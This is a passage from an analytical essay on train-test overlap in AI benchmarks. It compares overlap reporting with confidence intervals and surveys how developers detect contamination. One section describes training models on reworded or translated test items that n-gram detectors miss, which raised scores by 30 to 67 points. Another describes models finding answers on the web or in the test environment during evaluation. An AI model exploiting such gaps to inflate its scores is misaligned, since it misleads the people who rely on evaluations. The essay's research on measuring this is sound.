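where *s* is the score and *n* the number of items. The 95% confidence interval is *s* ± 1.96 × *SE*. For a score of 80% on 500 items, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points and the interval is 80% ± 3.5, or 76.5% to 83.5%. On 5,000 items the same score has an interval of 80% ± 1.1, or 78.9% to 81.1%. Ten times as many items make the interval about a third as wide, because *n* is under a square root.

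The 95% means that if researchers drew many fresh tests and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average. It does not strictly mean that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it, although most people read it that way. Ian Arawjo, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, mentions this distinction in a footnote to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* and considers it largely irrelevant to practical decisions. With large samples, the interval is usually almost the same as a Bayesian "credible interval", for which the common reading is correct.

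A more serious misreading is to treat the interval as a limit on all the error in the score. The interval accounts only for sampling error, so it does not widen if the test measures the wrong ability or the model has already seen some of the questions.

### An error that more items do not reduce

Suppose a model saw 10% of a test's items in training, solves all of those, and scores 80% overall. By the mixture formula, its accuracy on unseen items is 77.8%, so the score is 2.2 points too high. This error is systematic, meaning that it shifts the score in one direction, and adding items does not shrink it as long as the model has seen the same share of the new items.

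| Items in the test | 95% interval around a score of 80% | Inflation from overlap | Share of such intervals that would contain 77.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 76.5% to 83.5% | 2.2 points | 76% |
| 5,000 | 78.9% to 81.1% | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 50,000 | 79.6% to 80.4% | 2.2 points | almost none |

The last column assumes that researchers repeat the test many times with a new set of items, and that the model has seen a tenth of the items each time. With 500 items, the interval includes the true figure most of the time, but only because it is so wide. With 5,000, it misses the true figure 39 times out of 40, though it is still labeled "95%". The arithmetic is correct, but the interval is for the model's average over a population of questions of which it has seen a tenth, while readers want the average over questions it hasn't seen.

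Survey researchers know this problem well. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, examined polling before the 2016 US presidential election. Donald Trump's supporters were very slightly less likely than other voters to report their choice, with a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting him and giving a recorded answer. Meng calculated that with this correlation, 2.3 million responses would estimate Trump's support no more accurately than a truly random sample of about 400 people. He calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

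A similar calculation works for benchmarks. In the example with 10% overlap, the 5,000-item test has the same average squared error as a clean test of about 330 items. Making it longer barely helps, since even an infinitely long test with the same overlap would be no more accurate than a clean test of 350 items. If the model had seen 30% of the items and solved them all, that limit would fall to 28 items.

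Meng's formula does not apply directly to overlap, because it deals with who ends up in the sample and assumes that the recorded answers are trustworthy. Meng warns that the problem is much harder when they are not. Overlap presents this harder problem, because even if the test contains the right questions, some of the model's answers come from memory. The general lesson still applies, as does his recommendation that statisticians working with large, imperfect datasets shift their attention from standard errors to systematic errors.

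The mistake has happened on a large scale. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The largest recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook. By May 2021 its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, and its confidence intervals were too narrow to see on a graph. An online panel of about 1,000 people, run by Axios and Ipsos with more careful recruitment, had much wider intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 surveys. The Facebook survey's estimate of the national vaccination rate in April was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people.

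The Facebook survey's error had grown from a few points in January, so the survey got the trend wrong as well as the level. Benchmark scores could go wrong in the same way. If copies of a test spread across the web, later models will tend to have been trained on more of it than earlier ones, and part of any rise in scores will come from that extra exposure.

These cases weaken the comparison, because an overlap figure and a confidence interval concern different errors. But they also strengthen the proposal, because a developer who tests on thousands of items and publishes a narrow interval without an overlap figure may give readers more misplaced confidence than one who publishes only the score. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, quotes the view that error bars should show "the total error, not just the sampling error". On that view, developers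 who publish intervals have an additional reason to publish overlap.

### What the analogy gets right

The comparison works better for who should report, where, and with how much freedom. Statisticians expect researchers who publish an estimate to supply the interval without being asked. Zhang and colleagues place the duty on developers for the same reason, since developers decide to publish a score and choose which benchmarks to cite.

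Where the overlap figure appears also matters. *Confidence intervals rather than P values* (Gardner and Altman, 1986) urged medical researchers to report intervals for their major findings in both the main text and the abstract, which many people read instead of the paper. The equivalent of the abstract for an AI model would be the table of scores in the launch announcement. An overlap figure in an appendix to a technical report would reach few of the people who see the score.

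Statisticians also let authors choose their method, provided they describe it. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with "arbitrary reporting criteria imposed by a third party". Machine-learning conferences already work this way. They ask authors, in a checklist reproduced in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), to state which sources of variation their error bars capture, how they calculated the bars and what they assumed. The same questions would suit an overlap report with few changes. The developer would state which stages of training it searched, how it defined a match and what it assumed about copies it could not recognise.

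*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a paper on training safer models, is a good example of how to report confidence intervals. It gives 95% intervals throughout and explains how it calculated each kind. It also lists sources of variation that the intervals leave out, such as inconsistent marking by the AI judge and the differences that would come from retraining the model from another random starting point. The list does not mention train-test overlap, but it would be an obvious place to do so.

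### An agreed quantity and a developer's count

Authors can safely choose how to calculate a confidence interval because the standard methods give nearly the same result. For a score of 80% on 500 items, the simple formula gives 76.5% to 83.5%. The Wilson method, which works better with small samples and extreme scores, gives 76.3% to 83.3%, a difference too small to change a reader's conclusion.

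Confidence intervals can still be miscalculated. Many benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and one misreading of it may lead a model to get them all wrong. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions but only 588 passages. When Miller accounted for this grouping, the standard error was three times as large as the simple formula suggested. He concludes that the intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report, one of the few to give any, are probably too narrow for reading tests. For some other tests they are probably too wide, because the report used the formula for right-or-wrong answers on items that allowed partial credit.

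Researchers are still working on how to calculate confidence intervals for benchmark scores. NIST tested 22 leading models on three benchmarks to show the value of generalized linear mixed modelling, which estimates the difficulty of the items along with the accuracy of the models. NIST found that it measured uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. But everyone in these debates is trying to estimate the same error, which comes from having drawn these items instead of others, so a statistician who forgot to allow for grouped questions would accept the correction.

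No such agreement exists for overlap. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that developers use different methods, and that even one developer's figures for different models can vary without a clear reason. They also say that they are ultimately interested in how well a model generalises, and that the various types of overlap are hard to capture in one statistic. A developer that reports "10% overlap" has counted matches by its own definition. Another could search the same data for the same test and report a very different number without either being wrong.

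The history of confidence intervals offers some encouragement. Medical editors wanted them at a time when most statistics textbooks did not explain how to calculate the kinds they needed. Gardner and Altman put formulas in their article and then published a textbook with software. Zhang and colleagues hope that more reporting of overlap will likewise lead to better and more uniform methods. But Gardner and Altman were spreading methods that statisticians already had, while overlap researchers still have to settle what to measure. The analogy supports asking developers to publish an overlap figure with its method, but gives less reason to expect that readers will soon be able to compare figures between companies.

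### Who can calculate it

If a developer leaves out the confidence interval, a reader can usually calculate it, because the simple formula needs only the score and the number of items. For example, the best published score on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 programming problems, was 80.9% when OpenAI abandoned the benchmark. The 95% interval for that score is about ±3.4 points.

More refined calculations need the result for each item, especially when readers want to compare two models on the same test. Because models tend to get the same questions wrong, comparing them question by question is more precise than comparing their totals. Miller gives an invented example in which one model scores 86.7% and another 83.6% on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. Even with this method, the 95% interval for the difference runs from a lead of 7.2 points to a deficit of 1.0, so the higher-scoring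 model may be no better. A reader can't calculate this interval from the published totals, but an outside researcher with access to both models can run the test again and collect the item-level results.

Readers can work out a missing confidence interval in a minute with a calculator or, at worst, by running the test again. They can't directly calculate a missing overlap figure, because it depends on training data that only the developer holds. If researchers have a duty to publish confidence intervals, the case for publishing overlap figures is in this respect stronger.

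Overlap figures are harder to check than confidence intervals. Others can easily expose a careless or dishonest interval by redoing the calculation, but readers have to trust the developer's overlap figure unless someone else is allowed to examine the training data.

### Whether the figure carries a guarantee

The "95%" in a confidence interval is how often the method should produce an interval that contains the true value, and researchers can test it. They can simulate thousands of tests with a known true score and count how many intervals contain it. Occasionally they can check real intervals against the true values, as Bradley and colleagues did with the Axios-Ipsos panel, whose intervals contained the true value 91% of the time.

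Unlike a confidence interval, an overlap figure has no stated chance of being wrong and doesn't give a range for the model's true ability. A reader who learns that a score is 80% and the overlap 10% still has to work out what the overlap implies about the score.

With one further step, however, a reader can turn the overlap into a range that does have a guarantee. Leaving sampling error aside, a score *s* with a share *a* of items seen puts the true accuracy *p* between (*s* − *a*)/(1 − *a*) and *s*, as the previous section showed. To allow for sampling error, replace *s* in the lower limit with *L*, the bottom of the ordinary 95% interval, and in the upper limit with *U*, its top. The wider range is

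(*L* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) to *U*

For a score of 80% on 5,000 items with 10% overlap, this gives a range of 76.5% to 81.1%, which contains the true 77.8% from the earlier example. On 500 items, the range is 73.9% to 83.5%. If the ordinary interval has its stated 95% success rate and exposure never makes a model worse, the wider range will contain *p* at least 95% of the time, however large the effect of exposure is.

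The guarantee holds only if the developer does not understate the overlap, *a*. Overstating it just makes the range wider than necessary. If the developer's search finds only 3% of the items when the model has seen 10%, the lower end on 5,000 items rises to 78.2%, and the range no longer includes 77.8%. A developer that wants its figure to work like a confidence interval should therefore count doubtful matches as overlap, even though this makes its score look less certain.

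### Closer comparisons

Other fields have had to report systematic errors, and their practice may be a better guide than the confidence interval. Survey research is the best documented of these fields. Its specialists distinguish sampling error from total error, which also includes errors from reaching the wrong people or getting inaccurate answers, but they have no routine way to report the total. According to Bradley and colleagues, tools for measuring the other errors separately are difficult to apply and rarely used. They could do their own analysis only because official vaccination counts gave them a true figure for comparison. The nearest equivalent for a benchmark is a matched set of newly written questions, which is expensive and usually available only late.

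Survey organisations do publish their methods, which allowed Bradley and colleagues to see that the Facebook survey did not adjust its results for education or race. The share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points lower in its weighted sample than in the adult population, and other data showed that they were less likely to have had a vaccine. This explained the direction of the error and part of its size. An overlap figure similarly describes how a test result came about, and lets readers see which way the score may be wrong, but not exactly by how much.

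A laboratory calibrating a set of weights usually draws up an uncertainty budget, which lists the scatter in its repeated readings alongside errors that repetition can't reveal, such as a reference weight that is slightly too heavy. It estimates the size of each error in the units of the final result, then combines them. In a budget for a benchmark score, the entry for exposure to test items would be the number of points it added. The share of items seen is only one input to that estimate. This standard is more demanding than the one Zhang and colleagues propose, because developers would also have to estimate the effect of the overlap they found.

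Clinical trials are a less numerical example. A trial can favour a new drug if doctors know which patients are receiving it, and enrolling more patients won't remove that bias. Trial reports therefore commonly describe how the researchers assigned patients to treatments and who knew the assignments. Reviewers often rate the risk of bias in broad categories, such as low or high, instead of calculating it. If a benchmark's overlap is hard to count, describing it clearly and assigning it a cautious category might be more honest than publishing a precise percentage.

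School and professional examinations face the most similar problem, because candidates sometimes see the questions in advance. Examiners treat this as a security problem, so they keep questions secret, replace old ones, look for suspicious answer patterns and may cancel a result. They do not ask candidates to estimate how much of the paper they had already seen. If AI evaluation followed that model, it would rely on secret or constantly renewed tests, and developers would not need to report overlap themselves.

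Zhang and colleagues favour such tests but do not think they are enough. If a test is private, the public must rely on its owner to judge its quality. A test made of recent material soon goes out of date as developers release new models, and regularly replacing the questions costs money and makes progress hard to track. They also expect public tests to remain the industry standard, and as long as that is true, developers will go on publishing scores from tests whose questions anyone can see.

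### What happened when journals asked for intervals

Medicine provides the best evidence of what a reporting norm can achieve. In the mid-twentieth century, medical researchers adopted significance testing, which produces a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the treatment had no effect. Many came to treat a *p*-value below 0.05 as proof of success and anything above it as failure. Gardner and Altman objected that this distracted from what doctors usually care about, the size of the difference between groups. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible sizes for that difference.

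Some editors did more than recommend intervals. Fidler (2006), in *Should Psychology Abandon p Values and Teach CIs Instead?*, describes how Kenneth Rothman, an assistant editor at the *American Journal of Public Health*, told authors to remove all references to statistical significance. Between 1982 and 1986, the share of the journal's articles that relied only on *p*-values fell from 63% to 6%, and the share with confidence intervals rose from 10% to 54%. Rothman later ran a stricter policy at *Epidemiology*, where by 2000 more than 90% of articles reported intervals and none contained a *p*-value. An international committee of medical editors also supported the change. By 2003, about 85% of articles in ten leading medical journals included intervals.

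Fidler writes that the policies transformed how medical results were reported, "if not interpreted". In the public-health journal, very few authors referred to their intervals when they discussed their findings.

Psychologists had been criticising significance tests for longer than doctors had. But when several psychology journal editors tried similar reforms, the changes were mostly small and short-lived, and rarely spread beyond a single journal. Guidelines from an American Psychological Association task force also appeared to have little effect. In 2003, 98% of empirical articles in ten leading psychology journals still used significance tests. One practical difference Fidler mentions is that medical researchers quickly got textbooks that explained the new methods, while psychologists had to wait until the 2000s.

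Some psychologists who reported confidence intervals still used them as significance tests. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, looked at ten articles, all from a leading psychology journal, that used a program that produces intervals instead of *p*-values. All ten checked only whether the interval included zero, which amounts to a significance test, and none discussed how precise the estimate was. This is a small sample covering one type of analysis, but it fits the pattern in medicine.

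Some psychologists have defended researchers who report confidence intervals but base their conclusions on something else. An interval around one group's average does not directly compare that group with another, so a researcher interested in the comparison may sensibly treat the interval as description. Similarly, neither an interval nor an overlap figure for a single model is enough to show that the model is better than a rival.

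Fidler also tested whether intervals are easy to understand. In one experiment, 55 ecology students interpreted the results of a study that was too small to be conclusive. When they saw the results as a significance test, 44% wrongly took them as evidence of no effect. With confidence intervals, 18% did. But in further experiments with 180 students, only 22% chose the correct description of an interval from a list, and 16% knew that intervals get narrower as samples get larger. Nearly three-quarters wrongly believed that a 90% interval is wider than a 95% one.

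Overlap figures have had no comparable test, and they seem at least as easy to misread. A reader could take "10% overlap" to mean that the score is ten points too high, although the real inflation might be two points or none. Another could take "0%" as proof that the training data contained none of the test, when it only means that the developer's search found no overlap. Medicine's experience suggests that a norm can get the figures printed within a few years, but that readers will need an explanation of what they imply for the score.

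Zhang and colleagues overstate the norm when they write that published results in statistics "must be accompanied by confidence intervals". That was close to the truth in leading medical journals by 2003, but not in psychology, and ecologists had paid intervals relatively little attention. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards? Not Necessarily So* (Tressoldi, Giofré and colleagues, 2013) examined psychological and medical articles published in 2011 and found that prestigious journals did not necessarily have better statistical practice. Not everyone in medicine welcomed the change, either. *P-values and confidence intervals* (1998), in a journal of clinical epidemiology, called the two methods "two sides of the same unsatisfactory coin" because both rest on the same calculation about the role of chance.

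### How often AI evaluations report uncertainty

AI research has been slow to adopt confidence intervals. When Miller proposed his methods in November 2024, he wrote that error bars were "noticeably absent" from ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks, and that companies usually printed the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading peer-reviewed conferences and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They did not cover benchmarks that companies release on their own.

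Bean and colleagues make separate recommendations about uncertainty and contamination, each with its own checklist, so they evidently don't think a confidence interval accounts for contamination. They direct both recommendations to the people who build benchmarks, whereas Zhang and colleagues want the developers who cite benchmarks to act.

Companies' safety reports are inconsistent in giving confidence intervals. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available at the time. Each company had used a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it. However, Google DeepMind left out the scores of human experts, which the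 other two had included. Under a reporting standard for such tests, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), each summary score should now come with a measure of uncertainty, and with the confidence level if that measure is an interval.

Error bars have become more common in 2026, but many are hard to interpret. Arawjo found that AI companies that draw them mostly show one standard error on each side of the score, often without a label. Such a bar contains the true value only about 68% of the time, although viewers tend to assume it almost certainly does. For a score of 80% on 500 items, it would extend 1.8 points each way instead of the 3.5 of a 95% interval, so two models could look clearly different even when their 95% intervals overlap. Anthropic said it had computed some of its bars by "bootstrap sampling", which estimates variation by repeatedly redrawing from the results, but didn't say what the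 bars represented. The only report Arawjo found that used 95% intervals for its error bars was from METR, a research organisation that tests how long a task AI models can complete.

Independent researchers are sometimes more careful. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning benchmark with 37 questions, estimates separately how much a model's result depends on the particular run, the choice of questions and the five people used for comparison. The best estimate puts GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but after allowing for all three sources of error, the researchers are 95% confident only that it is at the 86th percentile or higher. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) withholds a model's scores until repeated runs have shown how much they vary. It also uses private and synthetic test data to reduce contamination, but it treats any that remains as a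 threat to validity that depends on the particular evaluation, and does not quantify it.

Most developers still publish benchmark scores without confidence intervals, even though these take almost no effort to calculate, reveal no secrets and have had well-known formulas for decades. A developer could fairly reply to Zhang and colleagues that it is therefore odd to present overlap figures, which are harder to produce, as standard practice. This is a weak defence, because one omission does not excuse another, but the missing intervals do suggest that developers will not adopt a statistic just because it is useful and easy to produce.

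Medical journals succeeded with confidence intervals because an editor could refuse to print a paper, but AI developers mostly don't need an editor's permission to publish their scores. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers compare their models. It covers the announcements of 139 models that 11 major developers released in 2025, of which 112 highlighted at least one benchmark score. Of the 231 benchmarks in those announcements, 63.2% were used by only one developer. So even if every company published overlap figures with its scores, readers of the announcements couldn't compare those figures across developers for most benchmarks.

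## What an overlap report would measure and what it would miss

To publish an overlap figure, a developer has to decide what counts as a match between a test item and a training document. Most figures published so far come from comparing strings of text. This comparison is simple, but the result depends heavily on choices that readers can't see in the final percentage.

### From matching words to a percentage

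An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words or tokens. Developers have used several lengths, most commonly 13 tokens. The script that Zhang and colleagues offered to developers splits every test item into 13-grams and stores them in a hash table, where any entry can be looked up almost instantly. It then goes through the training data once and marks each 13-gram that is also in the table. It marks questions and reference answers separately, so a developer can tell whether only the question leaked. Finally, it converts the marks into a value for each item, and the item values into a percentage for the benchmark.

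There are several ways to calculate an item's value. Zhang and colleagues illustrate three of them with 3-grams and the sentence "this is a fake example sentence for showing how we compute metrics". A text of *k* words contains *k* − *n* + 1 n-grams, so this 12-word sentence contains ten 3-grams. Suppose three of the ten occur in the training data: "this is a", "is a fake" and "for showing how".

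| Measure | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Binary overlap | 1 if any n-gram matches, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap | Matching n-grams divided by all n-grams in the item | 3/10 |
| Token overlap | Words inside at least one matching n-gram divided by all words in the item | 7/12 |

Token overlap is higher than Jaccard overlap here because the three matches cover seven different words. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) describes another measure, Longest-Match, which counts only the longest matching stretch. In the example, that is "this is a fake", which gives a score of 4/12.

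The developer must also decide how high the value has to be for an item to count as overlapping. Under binary overlap, the example sentence counts. *Infini-gram mini* (2025), which presents a tool for searching very large text collections, labels an item by the share of its strings that occur in the data: clean below 20%, suspicious from 20% to below 80%, and dirty at 80% or above. A share of 3/10 would therefore be suspicious. Zhang and colleagues report a "likely" overlap only when at least 80% of the tokens match in both the question and the answer, so the example sentence, at 7/12, would not qualify.

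The length of the n-gram also matters, because short n-grams match by accident and long ones miss copies with small changes. With 13-grams, changing every thirteenth token of a copied question removes every match, which takes five substitutions in a 65-token question. A question shorter than 13 tokens contains no 13-grams, so it cannot match unless the developer makes an exception for short items.

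### Four developers' methods

Developers' methods for their 2023 and 2024 models differed in almost all of these choices. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each test item, and counted the item as contaminated if any of them occurred in the pretraining data. It then recalculated the score without those items. Because the strings are chosen at random, running the same check twice could flag different items. With three independent picks, the check would flag an item about 66% of the time if 30% of its possible strings were in the data (1 − 0.7³), and about 27% of the time if 10% were.

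OpenAI's overlap figures included about 0.6% for MMLU, 25% for the programming test HumanEval and 0% for Codeforces. Researchers later found that GPT-4 could solve old Codeforces problems but not new ones. OpenAI had scored the model on ten recent contests, so the 0% may well have been correct for those contests, even if the model had memorised older ones. GPT-4's rating on the ten contests was 392, which was below the 5th percentile and not the state-of-the-art result that Zhang and colleagues describe.

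For Llama 3.1, Meta looked for 8-grams that benchmark items shared with the training data, and counted an item as contaminated if the share of its tokens inside matches reached a threshold. It set the threshold separately for each benchmark, choosing the value that gave the largest statistically significant "estimated performance gain", the difference between the score on the whole benchmark and the score on its clean part. An advantage of this method is that it looks for overlap that affects scores. But if the matching items happen to be easier, the method will select the threshold that best separates easy items from hard ones, and the difference in difficulty will be counted as an effect of contamination.

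*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports train-test overlap of 98% for AGIEval, a collection of human exams, and 52% for Natural Questions, where the overlap had almost no effect on the score. Meta could not get a usable estimate for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

Before training Qwen2, Alibaba removed training sequences that shared too much text with a test. Besides n-grams, it used the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that occur in the same order in both texts, even if other tokens come between them. Alibaba removed a training sequence if this list had at least 13 tokens and was at least 60% as long as the shorter of the two texts. Afterwards, it excluded every test item that shared any 13-gram with the training data and recalculated the scores.

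Apple also removed documents before training if they shared a run of 4 to 13 tokens with a test, unless the run appeared more than 1,000 times. It did this for 12 of the 24 benchmarks it reported, so its overlap figure for those 12 is implicitly zero.

HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning, shows how little these figures have in common.

| Model | Rule | Published figure for HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
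| Llama 2 | At least 80% of an item's tokens lie in long matching runs | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8-grams, with a threshold chosen for this benchmark | 85% |
| Apple Intelligence | Matching documents removed before training | Implicit 0% |
| GPT-4 | No check, because OpenAI used a private version of the test | None |

Both Llama figures come from Meta, and the second is ten times the first. Some of that increase may be real, since Meta trained the later model on far more text, but nobody can tell how much. The figure for a single model also depends heavily on the threshold. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) lists 8–11% for Llama 2 on HellaSwag and parts of MMLU at a threshold of 80%, and 15–26% at a threshold of 20%.

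Separate analyses can still produce similar overlap figures. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023), an outside analysis of Llama 2, found overlap of 8.3% on HellaSwag, where Meta reported 8.4%, and 8.7% on MMLU, where Meta reported 11%. If developers agreed on a definition of overlap, their figures would probably be comparable enough to be useful.

### False alarms

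Many of the matches Zhang and colleagues found in the Pile reveal no answers. Examples include the name of a New York court and the full model number of a camera lens. Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to such false positives. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions that match because both offer the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

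A benchmark item can also be flagged because its pieces match text scattered across the training data. *Llama 2* (2023) warns that in such cases the model almost certainly never saw the whole item. Meta therefore repeated its analysis with minimum match lengths of 10 to 50 tokens. The only convincing signs that overlap had raised a score were on HellaSwag and the humanities section of MMLU.

Some stock phrases are still informative. Questions on the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) often ask which option "could be a complete and accurate list". Finding that phrase in the training data suggests that the data includes LSAT questions or similar ones, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on a particular test question.

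False alarms make a high overlap figure hard to interpret. When OpenAI checked GPT-3's benchmarks for overlap in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), it deliberately used a search that would flag too much rather than too little. The search flagged more than half the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing those items rarely changed the score. OpenAI concluded that either the search greatly overstated contamination or contamination made little difference, and could not tell which.

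They can also distort the clean-subset score. On 100 LSAT questions, GPT-4 scored 76% overall. It got 64% of the 39 flagged questions right and 84% of the other 61, the opposite of what you would expect if it had memorised the flagged ones. Perhaps the stock phrases were more common in harder types of question, but the analysis covered dozens of exams, so a few gaps this large could arise by chance. Either way, 84% is a poor estimate of how GPT-4 would do on a new LSAT, because the "clean" questions were not a fair sample of the exam.

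Sometimes a benchmark has no clean subset. OpenAI found that GPT-3's training data contained almost all of several benchmarks made from Wikipedia and children's books, so it left out the scores it had planned to publish for them. For PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, it kept the score but marked it with an asterisk. An overlap report could sensibly follow either precedent.

### Reworded and translated test items

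Misses are more serious than false alarms, because they make a score look more trustworthy than it is. For example, the MATH benchmark's test set includes the question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and its training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" These are the same question, but the longest run of words they share is "How many."

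Yang and colleagues tested how much a model could gain from such rewordings. They had a language model rephrase each item in three benchmarks, checked the result with a contamination detector, and had the item rephrased again if the detector flagged it. They then trained models with 13 billion parameters on the rephrased items and tested them on the originals.

| Benchmark | Before | After training on rephrased items | GPT-4 in 2023 |
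|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8% | 85.9% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval | 36.0% | 81.1% | 67.0% |

The model was Llama 2 for the first two tests and CodeLlama, a version for programming, for HumanEval. On these tests, a small model now matched or beat one of the best models of its day. Translating the questions worked almost as well. After training on MMLU questions in Chinese, the Llama model scored 80.9% on the English originals.

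Yang and colleagues also gave several detectors 100 pairs of original and rephrased items, mixed with 100 unrelated pairs. A 10-gram search didn't catch any of the rephrased or translated items. They had reworded the items until a detector no longer flagged them, which makes this result less surprising. They had also trained on the whole MMLU test 16 times. The experiment therefore shows that scores can be inflated by 30 to 67 points when the overlap figure is zero, but not that anything like this happens by accident.

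Yang and colleagues built a better detector to see how much overlap occurs by accident. For each test item, it finds the training documents with the most similar meaning, then uses GPT-4 to check whether any of them is the same problem. It found reworded versions of 16% and 19% of HumanEval's 164 problems in samples of two large code collections used for pretraining, and of 13% in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model. The CodeAlpaca overlap could have arisen without anyone copying the test, because the model may have reproduced problems from its training data.

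Those percentages need some caution because GPT-4 had to judge whether a match was a reworded test item or just a common exercise. One of the matches in CodeAlpaca, for example, is an exercise in adding up the numbers from 1 to *n*, which many programming courses include. On MMLU, whose questions are less generic, the same detector found only 0.5% overlap in each of two training sets.

*SoftMatcha 2* (2026), which describes a search tool that tolerates near matches, suggests that close variants add fairly little to the number of exact copies. In a collection of benchmarks with 2,564 items, exact matching flagged 338 and the more tolerant search flagged another 36. But a tool that looks for near matches in short runs of text will also miss a thoroughly rewritten question.

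### Which training data to search

A model's training data usually comes from several stages. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller sets of examples, and often train it further on human preferences or safety. Zhang and colleagues note that public reports often don't describe all these stages, and that developers may not have good internal records of them either.

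OpenAI searched only GPT-4's pretraining data. It considered the later training set too small to be likely to contain any particular test question, but "did not check explicitly". Experiments on forgetting by Bordt and colleagues suggest that even a small later set could matter, because a model has little time to forget what it sees near the end of training. Fine-tuning sets also contain many questions with answers, so they resemble tests more than ordinary web pages do. They are smaller and easier to search than pretraining data, and a developer that skipped them would leave out some of the most relevant data.

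Alibaba searched both the pretraining and post-training data of Qwen2 for overlap with test sets. Writer, a company that sells language models to businesses, did the same for Palmyra X using the script from Stanford and found some overlap on 13 of 27 test sets.

A company that builds on another developer's model may not have the original training data to check for overlap. Testing the finished model is no substitute, because it can miss earlier exposure to test problems. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examined whether models could complete test problems after seeing only the beginning. Some base models could complete many of them, but models fine-tuned from those bases showed almost no recall. An overlap report for such a model should name the base model and state whether its developer has published overlap figures.

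### Five ways to get hold of an answer

Even a perfect search of all the training data would find only some of the ways a model can know an answer in advance. In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues divided the ways a model can do this into five types, based on which precautions fail to stop them.

| Type | What gives the model the answer | Would an n-gram search find it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
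| Direct | The test item, whether copied, reworded or translated | Usually if copied, rarely if reworded | Keeping the test private, searching by meaning |
| Derivative | A document from which the designer wrote the item | Only if the item quotes the document | Tracing sources, questions that combine several sources |
| Temporal | Later news of an outcome that the item asks the model to predict | No | Questions about events after the training data ends |
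| Distributional | Many other problems with the same pattern | No | Changing names and numbers, then testing again |
| Acquired | Something the model finds during the test | No | Restricting access, reviewing what the model did |

Direct and derivative contamination can be hard to tell apart. Angulo and colleagues call contamination direct if keeping the test item private would have prevented the exposure. They therefore count a paraphrase of the item as direct, even though n-gram searches are bad at finding paraphrases. The genomics test was built from published case reports, so keeping its items private would not have prevented the exposure, and the contamination is derivative.

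Temporal contamination leaves no matching text because the test question may be newer than the training data. For example, a test might require a model to infer from old evidence which gene causes a disease. If scientists have since identified the gene and the training data includes their discovery, the model can recall the answer instead of inferring it.

Acquired contamination includes looking up answers on the web during the test and, if the model can read files, finding a solution that someone left in the test environment. An overlap figure would miss this because it depends on the particular run. A developer could accurately report no overlap for a model that looked up half the answers. Whoever ran the test usually has a record of what the model did, so this is one of the easier types of contamination to check for.

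The scheme's boundaries are not yet settled. Two coders who applied it to a set of published documents often disagreed about whether acquired contamination was possible in a given test. But the scheme does show that an overlap figure is narrow. It covers copied test items fairly well, and quoted sources to some extent. Readers who take "0% overlap" to mean "no contamination" are ruling out three other types that the search did not cover.

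### Practising for the test

The distributional type includes what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call training on the test task, which means using knowledge of a test to decide how to train a model. Many developers do this openly. A developer might add thousands of multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but found that it has a large effect on comparisons between models.

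One study tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by an average of 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a percentage point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

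The researchers also created a gap by giving this practice to only some of the older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the rest.

The pattern probably arose because the newer models had become better at multiple choice, not because they had memorised the questions. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no advantage in the usual format, which compares the probability a model assigns to each answer. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, as in MMLU, the newer models did clearly better.

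Two models could therefore both have 0% overlap on GSM8K and differ by almost 20 points, mainly because one was trained on similar problems. Whether that makes the score misleading depends on what the developer claims. A model trained on school arithmetic may really be better at school arithmetic, but its score is weaker evidence of a general ability to reason.

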